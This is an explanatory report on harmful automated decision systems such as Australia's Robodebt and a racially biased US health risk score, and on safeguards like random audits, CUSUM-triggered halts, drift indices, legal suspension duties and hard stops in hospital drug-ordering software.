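Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used a largely automated process to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefit policy. The process applied a fixed rule, without machine learning.

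The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department divided a person's annual pay by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had reported correctly. If they did not, it demanded that they repay the amount by which the supposed extra income would have reduced their benefits.

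Suppose a student earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, A$19,500 in all, then claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaged over the whole year, the student's pay is A$750 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden that amount in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the false debt is A$300 a fortnight, or A$3,900 in total. Averaging gives the right answer only for someone whose pay is steady all year. An expert who reported to the later public inquiry wrote in Austaxpolicy that steady pay was unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and particularly for students, because the tax year and the academic year differ.

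Before Robodebt, officials had used averaging fairly seldom, usually with the recipient's agreement and with other evidence that the result was reliable, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Under Robodebt, an average could be enough to establish a debt if the person did not reply. In pilots with 2,600 recipients in 2015, about 60 percent did not respond, far more than the department had assumed.

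The process made it hard to object. Moynihan's *Robodebt* describes letters that did not state the period of the alleged overpayment or give a phone number for questions. On the website, clicking "Next" at the end of a long legal text meant agreeing that you owed the money, and many people clicked it while looking for a way to contest the debt. The department could take a person's tax refund and pass the remaining debt to private collectors. Since the debts went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, some people needed payslips five or more years old.

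### The warnings about Robodebt

Officials had good reason to doubt the scheme before it began. In 2014 a lawyer at Social Services advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The same year, Human Services compared averaged debts with ones that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95 percent differed. Averaging therefore rarely produced the correct sum, but this does not mean that 95 percent of people owed nothing, because a difference could be small or in the recipient's favour.

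Officials at Human Services responded to the legal objection by removing the references to averaging from the proposal. The cabinet committee that approved it in March 2015 was told there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The Attorney-General's Department and Moynihan describe further warnings once the scheme was running.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
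| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told managers that the process did not gather enough information to establish a debt | The process continued; she wrote to the department's head a year later, who did not engage with her concerns |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare organisation, asked the government to suspend the scheme | The minister improved some procedures and kept averaging |
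| By July 2017 | Families of at least two people who had died by suicide said the scheme was a factor | Officials looked at individual cases but did not review the whole scheme |
| Mid-2017 | The consultancy PwC had almost finished a critical report | The department never took delivery of it |
| July 2017 | A senior barrister, Peter Hanks, criticised the scheme at a legal conference | The department's head received a summary; the department did not seek outside legal advice |
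| August 2018 | A law firm sent Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful | Averaging continued for more than a year |

An investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about government, made Robodebt harder to stop. The investigation began in January 2017. Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice and obtained a new opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. When the Ombudsman's office asked more questions, the department sent both opinions but falsely said that Human Services had changed the scheme to address the concerns in the 2014 advice. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was consistent with the law, and both departments then cited the report in response to criticism.

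On 8 March 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled that income averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Human Services did not appeal and kept averaging other people's incomes. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted to the inquiry that she had never read the decision.

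There were other such rulings. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the inquiry counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the legal provisions that might have made it unlawful. More than 400,000 people had debts, so the 431 cases amount to about one for every thousand people. These rulings also received little publicity. Terry Carney, a tribunal member who ruled against the scheme five times in 2017, told ABC News (2023) that an unsuccessful appeal by the department would have made his decisions public and could have halted the scheme.

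Even the public argument about accuracy used the wrong number. Human Services said that about 80 percent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20 percent the error rate. But a debt could stand just because someone had not replied, or had replied without their old payslips. Some of the 80 percent were also errors, and neither side knew how many.

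The government had warnings about Robodebt but no rule for stopping the scheme after a certain number of complaints or lost cases. Many of the warnings went to officials who had helped to design the scheme or had to deliver its savings. Moynihan notes that the government measured success by gross savings and had aimed for A$4.77 billion. By that measure, a false debt counted as a success if the person paid it.

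### How Robodebt ended

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Moynihan counts nearly 381,000 people who received compensation or had their debts cleared, and values the settlement at A$1.8 billion. By either count, the scheme affected several hundred thousand people over more than four years.

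A new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to obtain evidence. In its July 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had been apparent by the beginning of 2017, when the government should have abandoned or drastically changed it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It recommended that where government automates decisions, people should have a clear way to seek a review, the process should be explained in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. Several recommendations concerned the tribunal, including setting up a system to bring important rulings to senior officials and publishing first-instance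 decisions. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, which counts 56 recommendations, accepted all of them fully or in principle.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One, at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services while the cabinet proposal was being prepared in 2015. The other, at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence to prove a crime. It thought that reforms already made to the budget process and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman should prevent this kind of corruption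 from happening again.

Rules for the automated systems themselves have come more slowly. That same month Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, was still calling for a law on how the public service uses them, with mandatory transparency, safeguards and oversight. Chaney (2026) argued in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* that advances in AI made such a law increasingly urgent.

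### A health score that predicted cost

Robodebt's victims at least received a demand they could dispute. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found a harm that patients had almost no chance of noticing. American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, scores of this type covered about 200 million people a year. At the hospital that provided the data, patients above the 97th percentile of one widely used score automatically qualified for the programme, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

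The score was supposed to identify people with complex health needs, but it predicted patients' care costs for the following year. Sicker people generally receive more care, which makes cost seem a reasonable stand-in for need, but Black patients received less care than equally ill White patients. For the same number of chronic illnesses, their care cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Poorer access to care, distrust and discrimination could contribute to this gap. The score did not use race as an input, yet it reproduced the gap because it predicted cost accurately.

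Obermeyer and colleagues compared scores with the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the threshold for an automatic place in the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill. This raised the share of automatic places that went to Black patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

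A manager who checked the score against the costs it was meant to predict would have found little wrong. In the top 5 percent of scores, costs the next year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The researchers found the bias only when they compared scores with patients' health, which required the score's inputs, its outputs and the patients' medical records. Outside researchers rarely get all three, because companies generally keep such algorithms private.

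The visibility formula gives zero for this case because patients did not apply for the programme, so those left out had no refusal to appeal. Doctors could have noticed that some sick patients were missing out, but their decisions corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the figure to 26.9 percent.

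The researchers then took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the two groups changed the target to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. They kept the existing inputs and training process, and planned to use the results in a later version of the product.

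### Whether slow harm leaves more time to act

Slow harm is arguably easier to contain than a market crash. Knight Capital's trading failure was over in 45 minutes. When mistakes build up over months or years, managers have time to investigate, take legal advice and correct the system, so they may not need a circuit breaker that acts before people have time to assess the problem.

Robodebt supports part of this argument. The royal commission thought the problems were plain at the start of 2017, when the scheme had about two-thirds of its time left to run. Stopping it then would have prevented a great deal of harm. Carney told ABC News that there might have been only a few hundred victims if the department had acted on his decisions. That is probably too optimistic, because he made those decisions in 2017 and the scheme had been raising debts since mid-2015.

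But officials also had time to defend the scheme. They renamed the online system, obtained a more favourable legal opinion and answered critics with prepared statements. The total harm built up slowly, but each person faced a sudden demand for money. Stopping the scheme later could not undo a suicide or every loan people took out to pay a false debt.

The health score could also have been corrected for years, but the problem went unnoticed until researchers compared the scores with patients' health. The manufacturer then confirmed the problem and helped test a remedy. Obermeyer and colleagues cautioned that other developers might not do the same. This manufacturer could keep selling its product after changing what the score predicted, whereas the Australian government would have had to give up savings it had already budgeted for.

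## Automatic halts when errors rise

Officials had years to stop Robodebt, but those with the power to stop it had promised its savings. A circuit breaker would automatically halt adverse decisions once the measured error rate passed a preset limit, so the initial halt would not depend on such officials. Measuring that rate is the hard part. Successful appeals are such a poor guide that an agency or insurer has to look for its own mistakes.

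### Auditing a random sample

Suppose a computer picks 100 adverse decisions at random each week. Staff who had no part in the decisions, and who don't report to the managers responsible for them, redo each case and record whether the decision was right. Everyone with an adverse decision is equally likely to be sampled, including people who would never appeal.

The auditors have to compare each decision with the law and the person's actual circumstances. If they only check that the software followed its specification, they will miss any error in the specification. An auditor who accepted income averaging would have passed most Robodebt debts as correct. A proper check may mean phoning the claimant or asking an employer for payslips. At two hours a case, 100 audits a week would need five or six full-time auditors.

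Audits work best in welfare, where the rules and evidence usually determine the correct decision. In healthcare, doctors may disagree about whether a patient needed a scan, so an insurer might count a refusal as wrong only if two auditors would both have approved the scan. In credit, an audit can find a wrong income figure or someone else's missed payment attributed to the applicant, but it cannot establish whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

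### The cumulative sum test

An agency can decide when to halt by using the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which updates a running total after every case. The statistician E. S. Page published the test in 1954 for factory production. If the agency instead halted whenever its monthly error rate was too high, it would have to wait for each month to end and would ignore evidence from earlier months.

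The agency first chooses two error rates. One, *p*₀, is the rate it can tolerate, and the other, *p*₁, is a rate bad enough that it wants to know quickly. The total starts at zero and changes as follows, where ln is the natural logarithm:

- for each error, add ln(*p*₁/*p*₀);
- for each correct decision, add ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)), which is a negative number;
- if the total falls below zero, set it back to zero;
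- if the total reaches a threshold *h*, halt.

Each step depends on how much more likely the latest result is at the higher error rate than at the lower one. With *p*₀ at 5 percent and *p*₁ at 10 percent, an error is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln 2, or about 0.693. A correct decision is only slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it subtracts about 0.054. It therefore takes about 13 correct decisions to cancel one error.

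While 5 percent of decisions are wrong, the total tends to drift down and stay near zero. If the rate rises to 10 percent, the total gains an average of 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054, or about 0.021, per case. If *h* is 4, dividing it by this gain gives roughly 190 audited cases to reach the limit, which would take about two weeks at 100 audits a week and over four months at 10. The true average is nearer 160 because the floor at zero raises the total whenever it would go negative. Without the floor, a year of good decisions would push the total far below zero, and a newly faulty system could make many mistakes before the total climbed back.

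A very inaccurate system would cross the threshold quickly. About 93 percent of the fraud accusations from Michigan's MiDAS system were wrong, and at that rate the total would have passed the threshold of 4 around the sixth or seventh audit.

This depends on setting *p*₀ at a rate the agency ought to tolerate. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues point out in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models* that their version of CUSUM needs an initial period in which the system works properly, to define normal. Robodebt and MiDAS had no such period, so a baseline drawn from their first months would have made false debts and accusations look normal.

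### False alarms and delay

Even when the error rate stays at 5 percent, an unlucky run of cases will eventually push the total past the threshold. Raising the threshold makes this rarer but slows the detection of real problems. The table gives approximate averages for the same two error rates.

| Threshold *h* | Audits to detect a rise to 10% | Audits between false alarms | False alarms at 100 audits a week |
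|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 110 | 1,300 | Every 3 months |
| 4 | 160 | 4,000 | Every 9 months |
| 5 | 210 | 11,000 | Every 2 years |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 roughly doubles the delay but makes false alarms more than eight times rarer, which seems worthwhile if a halt is disruptive. Prathapan and colleagues, half of whom work at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, found a similar trade-off when they simulated a fall in a diagnostic model's daily performance score from 0.86 to 0.83. One setting detected the fall after 27 days on average and gave a false alarm about every 404 days. A setting chosen to give fewer false alarms took 184 days, with a false alarm every 8,197 days. The FDA has since built the method into a free tool. According to DIDSR's *AIM-CU documentation*, the user enters an acceptable false-alarm rate and gets back the settings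 and the expected delay.

An agency can shorten the delay without lowering the threshold by doing more audits. Suppose it makes 10,000 adverse decisions a month, and the share that are wrong doubles from 5 to 10 percent. About 115 more people would then receive a wrong decision each week. With a threshold of 4, roughly 180 more people would receive one before the halt if the agency did 100 audits a week, and more than 1,800 if it did 10.

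Small organisations have fewer cases to audit. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, simulated CUSUM charts for German hospitals that treated about 7, 42 or 105 patients a year for a given condition. Most of the charts had a low chance of detecting a real deterioration within the year, and at the small hospitals most failed to detect it. A small council that decides a few dozen housing claims a year would have the same problem.

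A modest rise in errors is also hard to detect. With the settings above, the total increases on average only if more than about 7.2 percent of decisions are wrong, so a rise from 5 to 7 percent would take more than 500 audits to detect. This matters because a small overall rise can result from a large rise in one group. If a tenth of claimants belong to a minority whose error rate jumps from 5 to 30 percent, while the rate for everyone else stays at 5 percent, the overall rate rises only to 7.5 percent.

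The agency could test each group separately, but each test would have fewer cases, and running more tests would produce more false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits how clinical risk models perform for different groups of patients, suggests that a higher threshold can reduce false alarms without missing many more shifts. In 48 simulated runs with a deliberate shift, doubling the threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11 and reduced detected shifts only from 41 to 38. The typical delay in detection also stayed short. However, shifts chosen by a researcher may be easier to detect than real ones.

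### How hospitals respond to an alarm

The UK's transplant service, NHS Blood and Transplant, runs CUSUM tests on deaths and failed transplants at each centre. After an alarm, NHSBT's *Standard Operating Procedure for Transplanting Centre Following a Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Signal* (2025) requires the centre to explain every case that contributed to it, usually within four to six weeks. If the explanation is poor or the alarms recur, a panel may visit. An alarm does not automatically close a centre, and officials may request a temporary closure only if problems persist and the centre does not make suitable changes. According to the procedure, one alarm usually does not mean a systemic problem, since the centre may have taken sicker patients or had bad luck.

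This caution makes sense when closing a transplant centre could lead to deaths, but it can make the response slow. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examines a system that has tested death rates at English hospitals since 2007. The letter notifying a hospital came a median of 15 weeks after its death rate crossed the threshold. Investigations that included a review of patients' notes took a median of one year.

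In 69 percent of the alerts the regulator pursued, hospitals found care they could improve, and in 25 percent they thought failings might have affected patients' outcomes. It is hard to say how many alerts were justified, because a team that reads two dozen patient files will often find something to improve, and the study had no comparison group of hospitals without alerts. Still, the results support using an alert to start an inquiry.

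A benefit agency could combine both responses, for example by starting an inquiry when the total reaches 3 and automatically holding adverse decisions when it reaches 5. The people running the system would also need to understand the total. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, noted that surgeons without statistical training find CUSUM hard to read, and designed a chart that also counts the complications beyond the expected number. An official is more likely to act on "60 more wrong refusals than expected" than on a total of 4.2.

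### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have long had to decide in advance when to stop a trial that may be harming people. An independent committee usually examines the results of a large trial several times while it is running. If the committee applied an ordinary statistical test each time, the risk of a false alarm would grow with every look. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) measured this increase for a medical prediction model in use. With a test set to a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the overall rate reached 21 percent after ten looks, but using a 0.5 percent rate at each look kept it to 3 percent.

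Trials deal with this by setting their stopping boundaries before they begin. Under Pocock's method, the committee uses the same strict limit at each look. Under the O'Brien–Fleming method, it requires very strong evidence at the first look and gradually less after that. Many trials also require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop because a treatment works.

In July 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, stopped its trial of combined oestrogen and progestin about three years early, after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up. It stopped because the rate of breast cancer had crossed the boundary for harm. The study's parallel trial of oestrogen alone continued because its results had not crossed a boundary.

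Welfare agencies and lenders could copy the fixed boundaries and the independent committee. They would find it harder to copy the control group, which shows what would have happened without the treatment. A trial committee normally treats a crossed boundary as a strong reason to stop, but it can use its judgement and weigh other evidence first.

### The population stability index

Lenders already watch their models with a much cheaper measure, the population stability index (PSI), which needs no audits and no repayment records. The lender divides applicants into bands, usually by score, and compares the share in each band now with the share when it built the model:

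PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ*/*bᵢ*)

Here *bᵢ* is the original share in band *i*, *aᵢ* is the present share, and Σ means adding up the results for all bands. Suppose 20 percent of applicants originally had low scores, 50 percent medium scores and 30 percent high scores, and the shares are now 40, 40 and 20 percent. The three bands contribute about 0.139, 0.022 and 0.041, so the index is 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, the distribution of scores is stable if the index is below 0.10, and action is needed if it is above 0.25. These limits have little statistical basis and don't account for the number of applicants. With ten bands and 100 recent applicants, chance alone would produce an average index of about 0.09.

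The index measures whether the applicants have changed, but the lender's decisions can get worse without any such change. If a recession doubles the risk of default for every kind of borrower but the same kinds of people apply, the index stays at zero. GARP, an association of risk professionals, explains that the index measures stability and does not show whether ratings have improved or deteriorated. The index would also have missed the bias in the American health score that predicted cost instead of need, since that bias was there from the start. A high figure is still a good reason to look more closely at a model, even though a low one is no evidence that its decisions are right.

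### Monitoring when outcomes arrive late

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how a model's decline can go undetected when input monitors miss it and outcomes arrive late. The simulation gradually changed how people's circumstances affected whether they sought mental health treatment, and a model predicting that choice became less precise. A monitor on the model's 22 inputs gave occasional alerts, but these appeared even before the change and were unrelated to its size. A monitor that compared predictions with outcomes caught the problem soon after it began when outcomes were available immediately. With the delays of months or years that are realistic in mental health, it gave no alarm before the simulation ended.

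The delay varies widely. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), card companies can treat most transactions as genuine after several days without a complaint, whereas insurance claims can take months or years to resolve and some clinical outcomes take years. CUSUM cannot shorten this delay. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) adapts the test to detect when a model's probabilities stop matching actual outcomes, for instance when borrowers with a predicted 10 percent risk begin to default at a rate of 15 percent, but the adapted test still requires data on who defaulted.

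Some newer methods are designed to monitor models without outcome data. One estimates a model's accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5 percent risk of default, the method predicts 50 defaults. Its prediction stays at 50 even if a recession has raised the real risk to 10 percent. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* reports that such estimates typically overstate performance when the link between inputs and outcomes has changed, which is when a lender most needs the warning. The Stanford institute HAI describes a system that checks the uncertainty of brain-scan software's predictions. This can warn doctors immediately, although software can also assign high confidence to wrong predictions.

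In medicine, even known outcomes can be misleading. If a model correctly warns that a patient is likely to develop an infection and the doctor prevents it, the records will show a false prediction. The model will therefore appear less accurate when doctors respond effectively to its warnings.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends spending money to learn outcomes in the cases that would be most informative. A health insurer could also pay for a small random sample of the scans it would otherwise refuse and record the results. This costs money, as do a lender's random loans to applicants below its cutoff, but the people selected get the scan or the loan.

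### What to halt

Once the total crosses the threshold, the organisation has to know what to switch off. Halting everything is simplest and easiest to verify. It is sensible if nobody knows what the fault affects, or if the software is also sending money to the wrong people. But in a benefit system it also stops correct payments, so it may do more harm than the fault.

Halting only adverse decisions avoids this. Approvals and existing payments continue, while the software places proposed refusals and cuts in a queue. New applicants in the queue receive nothing while they wait, unless the agency pays them provisionally or a person decides their cases.

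The cost of such a halt depends on the error rate. Suppose an agency is about to stop 1,000 payments of £400 a month, and 10 percent of these decisions are wrong. Halting for a month prevents 100 people from wrongly losing a total of £40,000, but also pays £360,000 to 900 people who are not entitled to it. The halt is worthwhile only if wrongly losing £400 harms a claimant more than nine times as much as an undue payment of £400 harms the public. That may well be true if the claimant would be evicted, but is less likely if the claimant has savings. At MiDAS's error rate, the same halt would protect £372,000 of rightful payments and pay £28,000 to people not entitled to it. A low threshold is therefore harder to defend than a high one, and a halt at 10 percent ought to be short and limited to the type of decision in which auditors found the errors.

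The third option is to go back to an older process. Before Robodebt, staff worked out debts from more detailed evidence, and they could have done so again. But an agency that automates its work often moves or dismisses the people who used to do it. If each caseworker can handle eight cases a day, 10,000 decisions a month would require about 60 caseworkers. The old process may also have been just as inaccurate, and nobody will know unless someone audited it.

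Knight Capital made its trading failure worse by going back to old code, so an agency should test its fallback before it needs it. It might do this by sending a small share of ordinary cases through the older process every month and auditing the results.

The agency also needs a rule for restarting. During a halt, the software can keep producing proposed decisions that do not take effect, and auditors can check them. Suppose the agency restarts only if auditors find at most 12 errors in 200 such cases. A system that is still wrong in 10 percent of cases would have about a 3 percent chance of passing, and one that is back to 5 percent would have about an 80 percent chance.

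### The 2023 Medicaid pause

American officials carried out a large halt of this kind in 2023. Medicaid is public health insurance for people on low incomes. A related programme, CHIP, covers children in families that earn somewhat more. States run both under federal rules. During the covid-19 pandemic, states kept nearly everyone on Medicaid enrolled, and in spring 2023 they began checking eligibility again.

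A state first tries to renew a person's cover automatically from information it already holds, such as wage records. If it cannot, it sends the family a form. If the person loses cover because the form did not come back, this is called a "procedural disenrolment", meaning the state never established that they were ineligible.

Many states' systems automatically checked the household as a whole, although the law required them to check each person. Income limits are usually higher for children than for adults. If a mother earned slightly too much for her own cover, the system could send a form for the entire household, even when the wage records showed that her children qualified. If she did not return it, the children lost their insurance too.

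On 30 August 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, wrote to every state. According to the AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2023), states with the fault had to immediately pause procedural disenrolments for the people affected and restore their cover retroactively. HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, noted that states that did not comply could lose extra federal funding.

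Three weeks later, Becker's *HHS pauses procedural Medicaid disenrollments in 30 states* reported that 30 states had acknowledged the problem, and that Nevada and Pennsylvania each put the number of people affected at more than 100,000. CMS announced in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. States could avoid the pause by ensuring that no eligible person would lose coverage because of the fault.

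The pauses were carefully limited. States could still renew people and remove those they had found ineligible, while the default for everyone affected by the fault was continued insurance. Retroactive cover also meant that Medicaid could pay some of the bills families had run up in the meantime, although it couldn't make up for children's missed appointments. CBPP's *Unwinding Watch*, a record kept by a policy research group, lists required pauses among the reasons that several states took longer to finish their renewals.

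The halt came about five months after the renewals restarted, and it was not automatic. Weekly audits of disenrolments might have exposed the fault within weeks, but only if the auditors had checked each child's eligibility under the law. Auditors who used the software's household test would have found nothing wrong.

### Legal duties to suspend a system

The European Union's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions, as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. If an organisation has reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk, including to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay. For systems used in benefits and credit scoring, these duties begin in December 2027.

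The law does not set an error rate that triggers this duty, so each organisation has to judge when it has "reason to consider" the system a risk. An organisation that never audits its decisions may not find one. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in existing financial law. The article also does not specify what should happen to people whose cases are waiting when the system stops, which may be the most important question in welfare.

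US federal agencies, by contrast, must "safely discontinue" the use of a "high-impact" AI system if it does not comply with the minimum practices in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office, OMB, issued in April 2025. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights, health, or access to credit and government benefits. Agencies had a year to introduce the practices, which include testing before use, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a chance to appeal.

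This duty depends on whether an agency has followed the required practices. A system with a 20 percent error rate could comply if the agency had tested it, monitored it and kept the right records. The memorandum also exempts limited pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work. The agency must normally publish a summary of each waiver. The definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so the memorandum would not cover a federal version of Robodebt. It also would not cover the state systems behind the Medicaid error, because it binds only federal agencies.

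The memorandum appears to be still in force, and the deadline for the minimum practices passed in April 2026. Since then, agencies have interpreted such requirements narrowly or given themselves the power to waive them. In August, FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported that the federal personnel agency thought some AI tools for evaluating job applicants probably fell outside the category that needs stricter risk management. In October, FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reported that the department's chief AI officer could now waive any requirement in its own AI directive, including its bans on particular uses. The officer can therefore keep a system running when the rules would otherwise stop it.

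### Keeping errors off the record

In markets, the magnet effect would make traders sell sooner as a halt approached. An audit threshold gives staff the opposite incentive, to keep the recorded error rate down. If the total is 3.5 and the threshold is 4, everyone involved knows that the next error will stop the system, create a backlog and prompt questions from senior managers.

An auditor can then call a wrong decision a "difference of interpretation", or set the case aside because the file is incomplete. A manager can ask to discuss doubtful cases before anyone records them, or have staff correct sampled cases before the auditor opens them. None of this requires an outright lie. If auditors reclassify three in ten errors, a true error rate of 10 percent is recorded as 7 percent, and detection takes an average of more than 500 audits instead of about 160.

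There is little direct evidence of how often staff would do this around a CUSUM threshold. Cecil and colleagues found problems with how hospitals had coded patients' records in half of the alerts that the regulator pursued. Such problems need not be deliberate, but they show how much an alarm can depend on how staff classify cases. The researchers who ran the system also withheld alerts for some procedures after hospitals questioned the coding. That may have been fair, but it meant that hospitals under scrutiny could stop some alerts by objecting.

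Several measures would make errors harder to hide. A second auditor could recheck a random share of the cases marked correct, without knowing the first verdict. The agency could add old cases with known mistakes to see how many the auditors catch. It could count a missing file as an error, so that losing one brings no benefit, and it could withhold the running total of errors from the managers whose system it might stop. The second auditor and the planted cases take staff time that could have gone into a larger sample, but they are probably worth it, since a larger sample is of little use if the auditors do not record what they find.

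## Hard limits on what a system may decide or do

An audit finds a wrong decision only after it has been made, and often after it has taken effect. The market access rule requires checks earlier, before an order reaches an exchange. A hospital, lender or welfare agency can likewise check a decision before a patient receives a drug or a deduction comes out of a benefit. But the check must be able to block the action, which Knight Capital's account limit could not do.

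A hard limit checks a proposed action against something fixed in advance, such as a maximum dose, a list of permitted drugs or a share of the person's income. Nobody has to establish whether the decision is right, so the check takes a fraction of a second and does not have to wait for the outcome. However, it lets through wrong decisions that fall within the limit and stops right ones that fall outside it.

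### Warnings and hard stops

In many hospitals, doctors order drugs through software that checks each order against the patient's record. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's medical organisation, describes a "nearly hard stop", which falls between a warning and a hard stop. It blocks a risky order unless the doctor certifies, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needs the drug.

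Some sources use "hard stop" for more than an outright block. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, also uses the term for a block that lifts once the user has consulted a pharmacist or specialist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study about a state law, applies it to any alert that a prescriber must answer before continuing. Under that definition, a prescriber can get past a hard stop by ticking "yes" to a question about compliance. A regulator that requires "hard stops" without defining them may therefore get alerts that users can clear by ticking a box.

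Doctors dismiss most ordinary warnings. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites research in which clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many overrides were probably correct, since the review also notes that many alerts had little clinical relevance. If only one alert in 20 points to a real danger, a doctor who dismisses them all is right 19 times out of 20, and soon stops reading them. Warnings can still help, as in *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a review of attempts to reduce unnecessary tests and treatments, where 12 of 28 studies of alerts had favourable results.

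### The trial of a nearly hard stop

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether a stronger barrier would work better. They studied the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in people who take warfarin. From August 2006, they randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to a nearly hard stop or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

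The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, and 342 set off an alert. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2 percent of the 194 alerts in the nearly-hard-stop group and 13.5 percent of the 148 in the other group.

The hospitals' ethics board ended the trial after six months because the stop had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, none of them was harmed, but some patients, including some people with HIV, do need both drugs, and about 300 patients a year at the hospitals still received both. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the stop was so obviously better that leaving half the clinicians without it would be unethical.

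It is hard to say whether the board was right to end the trial. Of the 194 alerts, 111 led to the desired response, compared with about 26 expected at the other group's rate. That is 85 more, or about 21 for each delayed treatment. The stop was therefore worth having if more than about one in 21 of the avoided combinations would have caused harm as serious as a delay, but the trial was not designed to measure how often they would have. Its main measure also tended to overstate the stop's benefit, because it counted giving up on an order that the patient needed as a "desired response".

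AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary from a US government patient-safety site, reports that the hospitals abandoned the alert and went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor.

A second trial by the same group, with 1,963 clinicians, tested a softer alert for warfarin combined with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Some clinicians had to respond to the alert before continuing, while the others saw a commercial alert that needed no response. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 25 percent of the alerts that required a response and 28 percent of those that did not, a difference easily explained by chance. The two trials used different drug pairs, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, requiring a response seems to have had no effect, whereas making the order difficult to place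 in the first trial had a large one.

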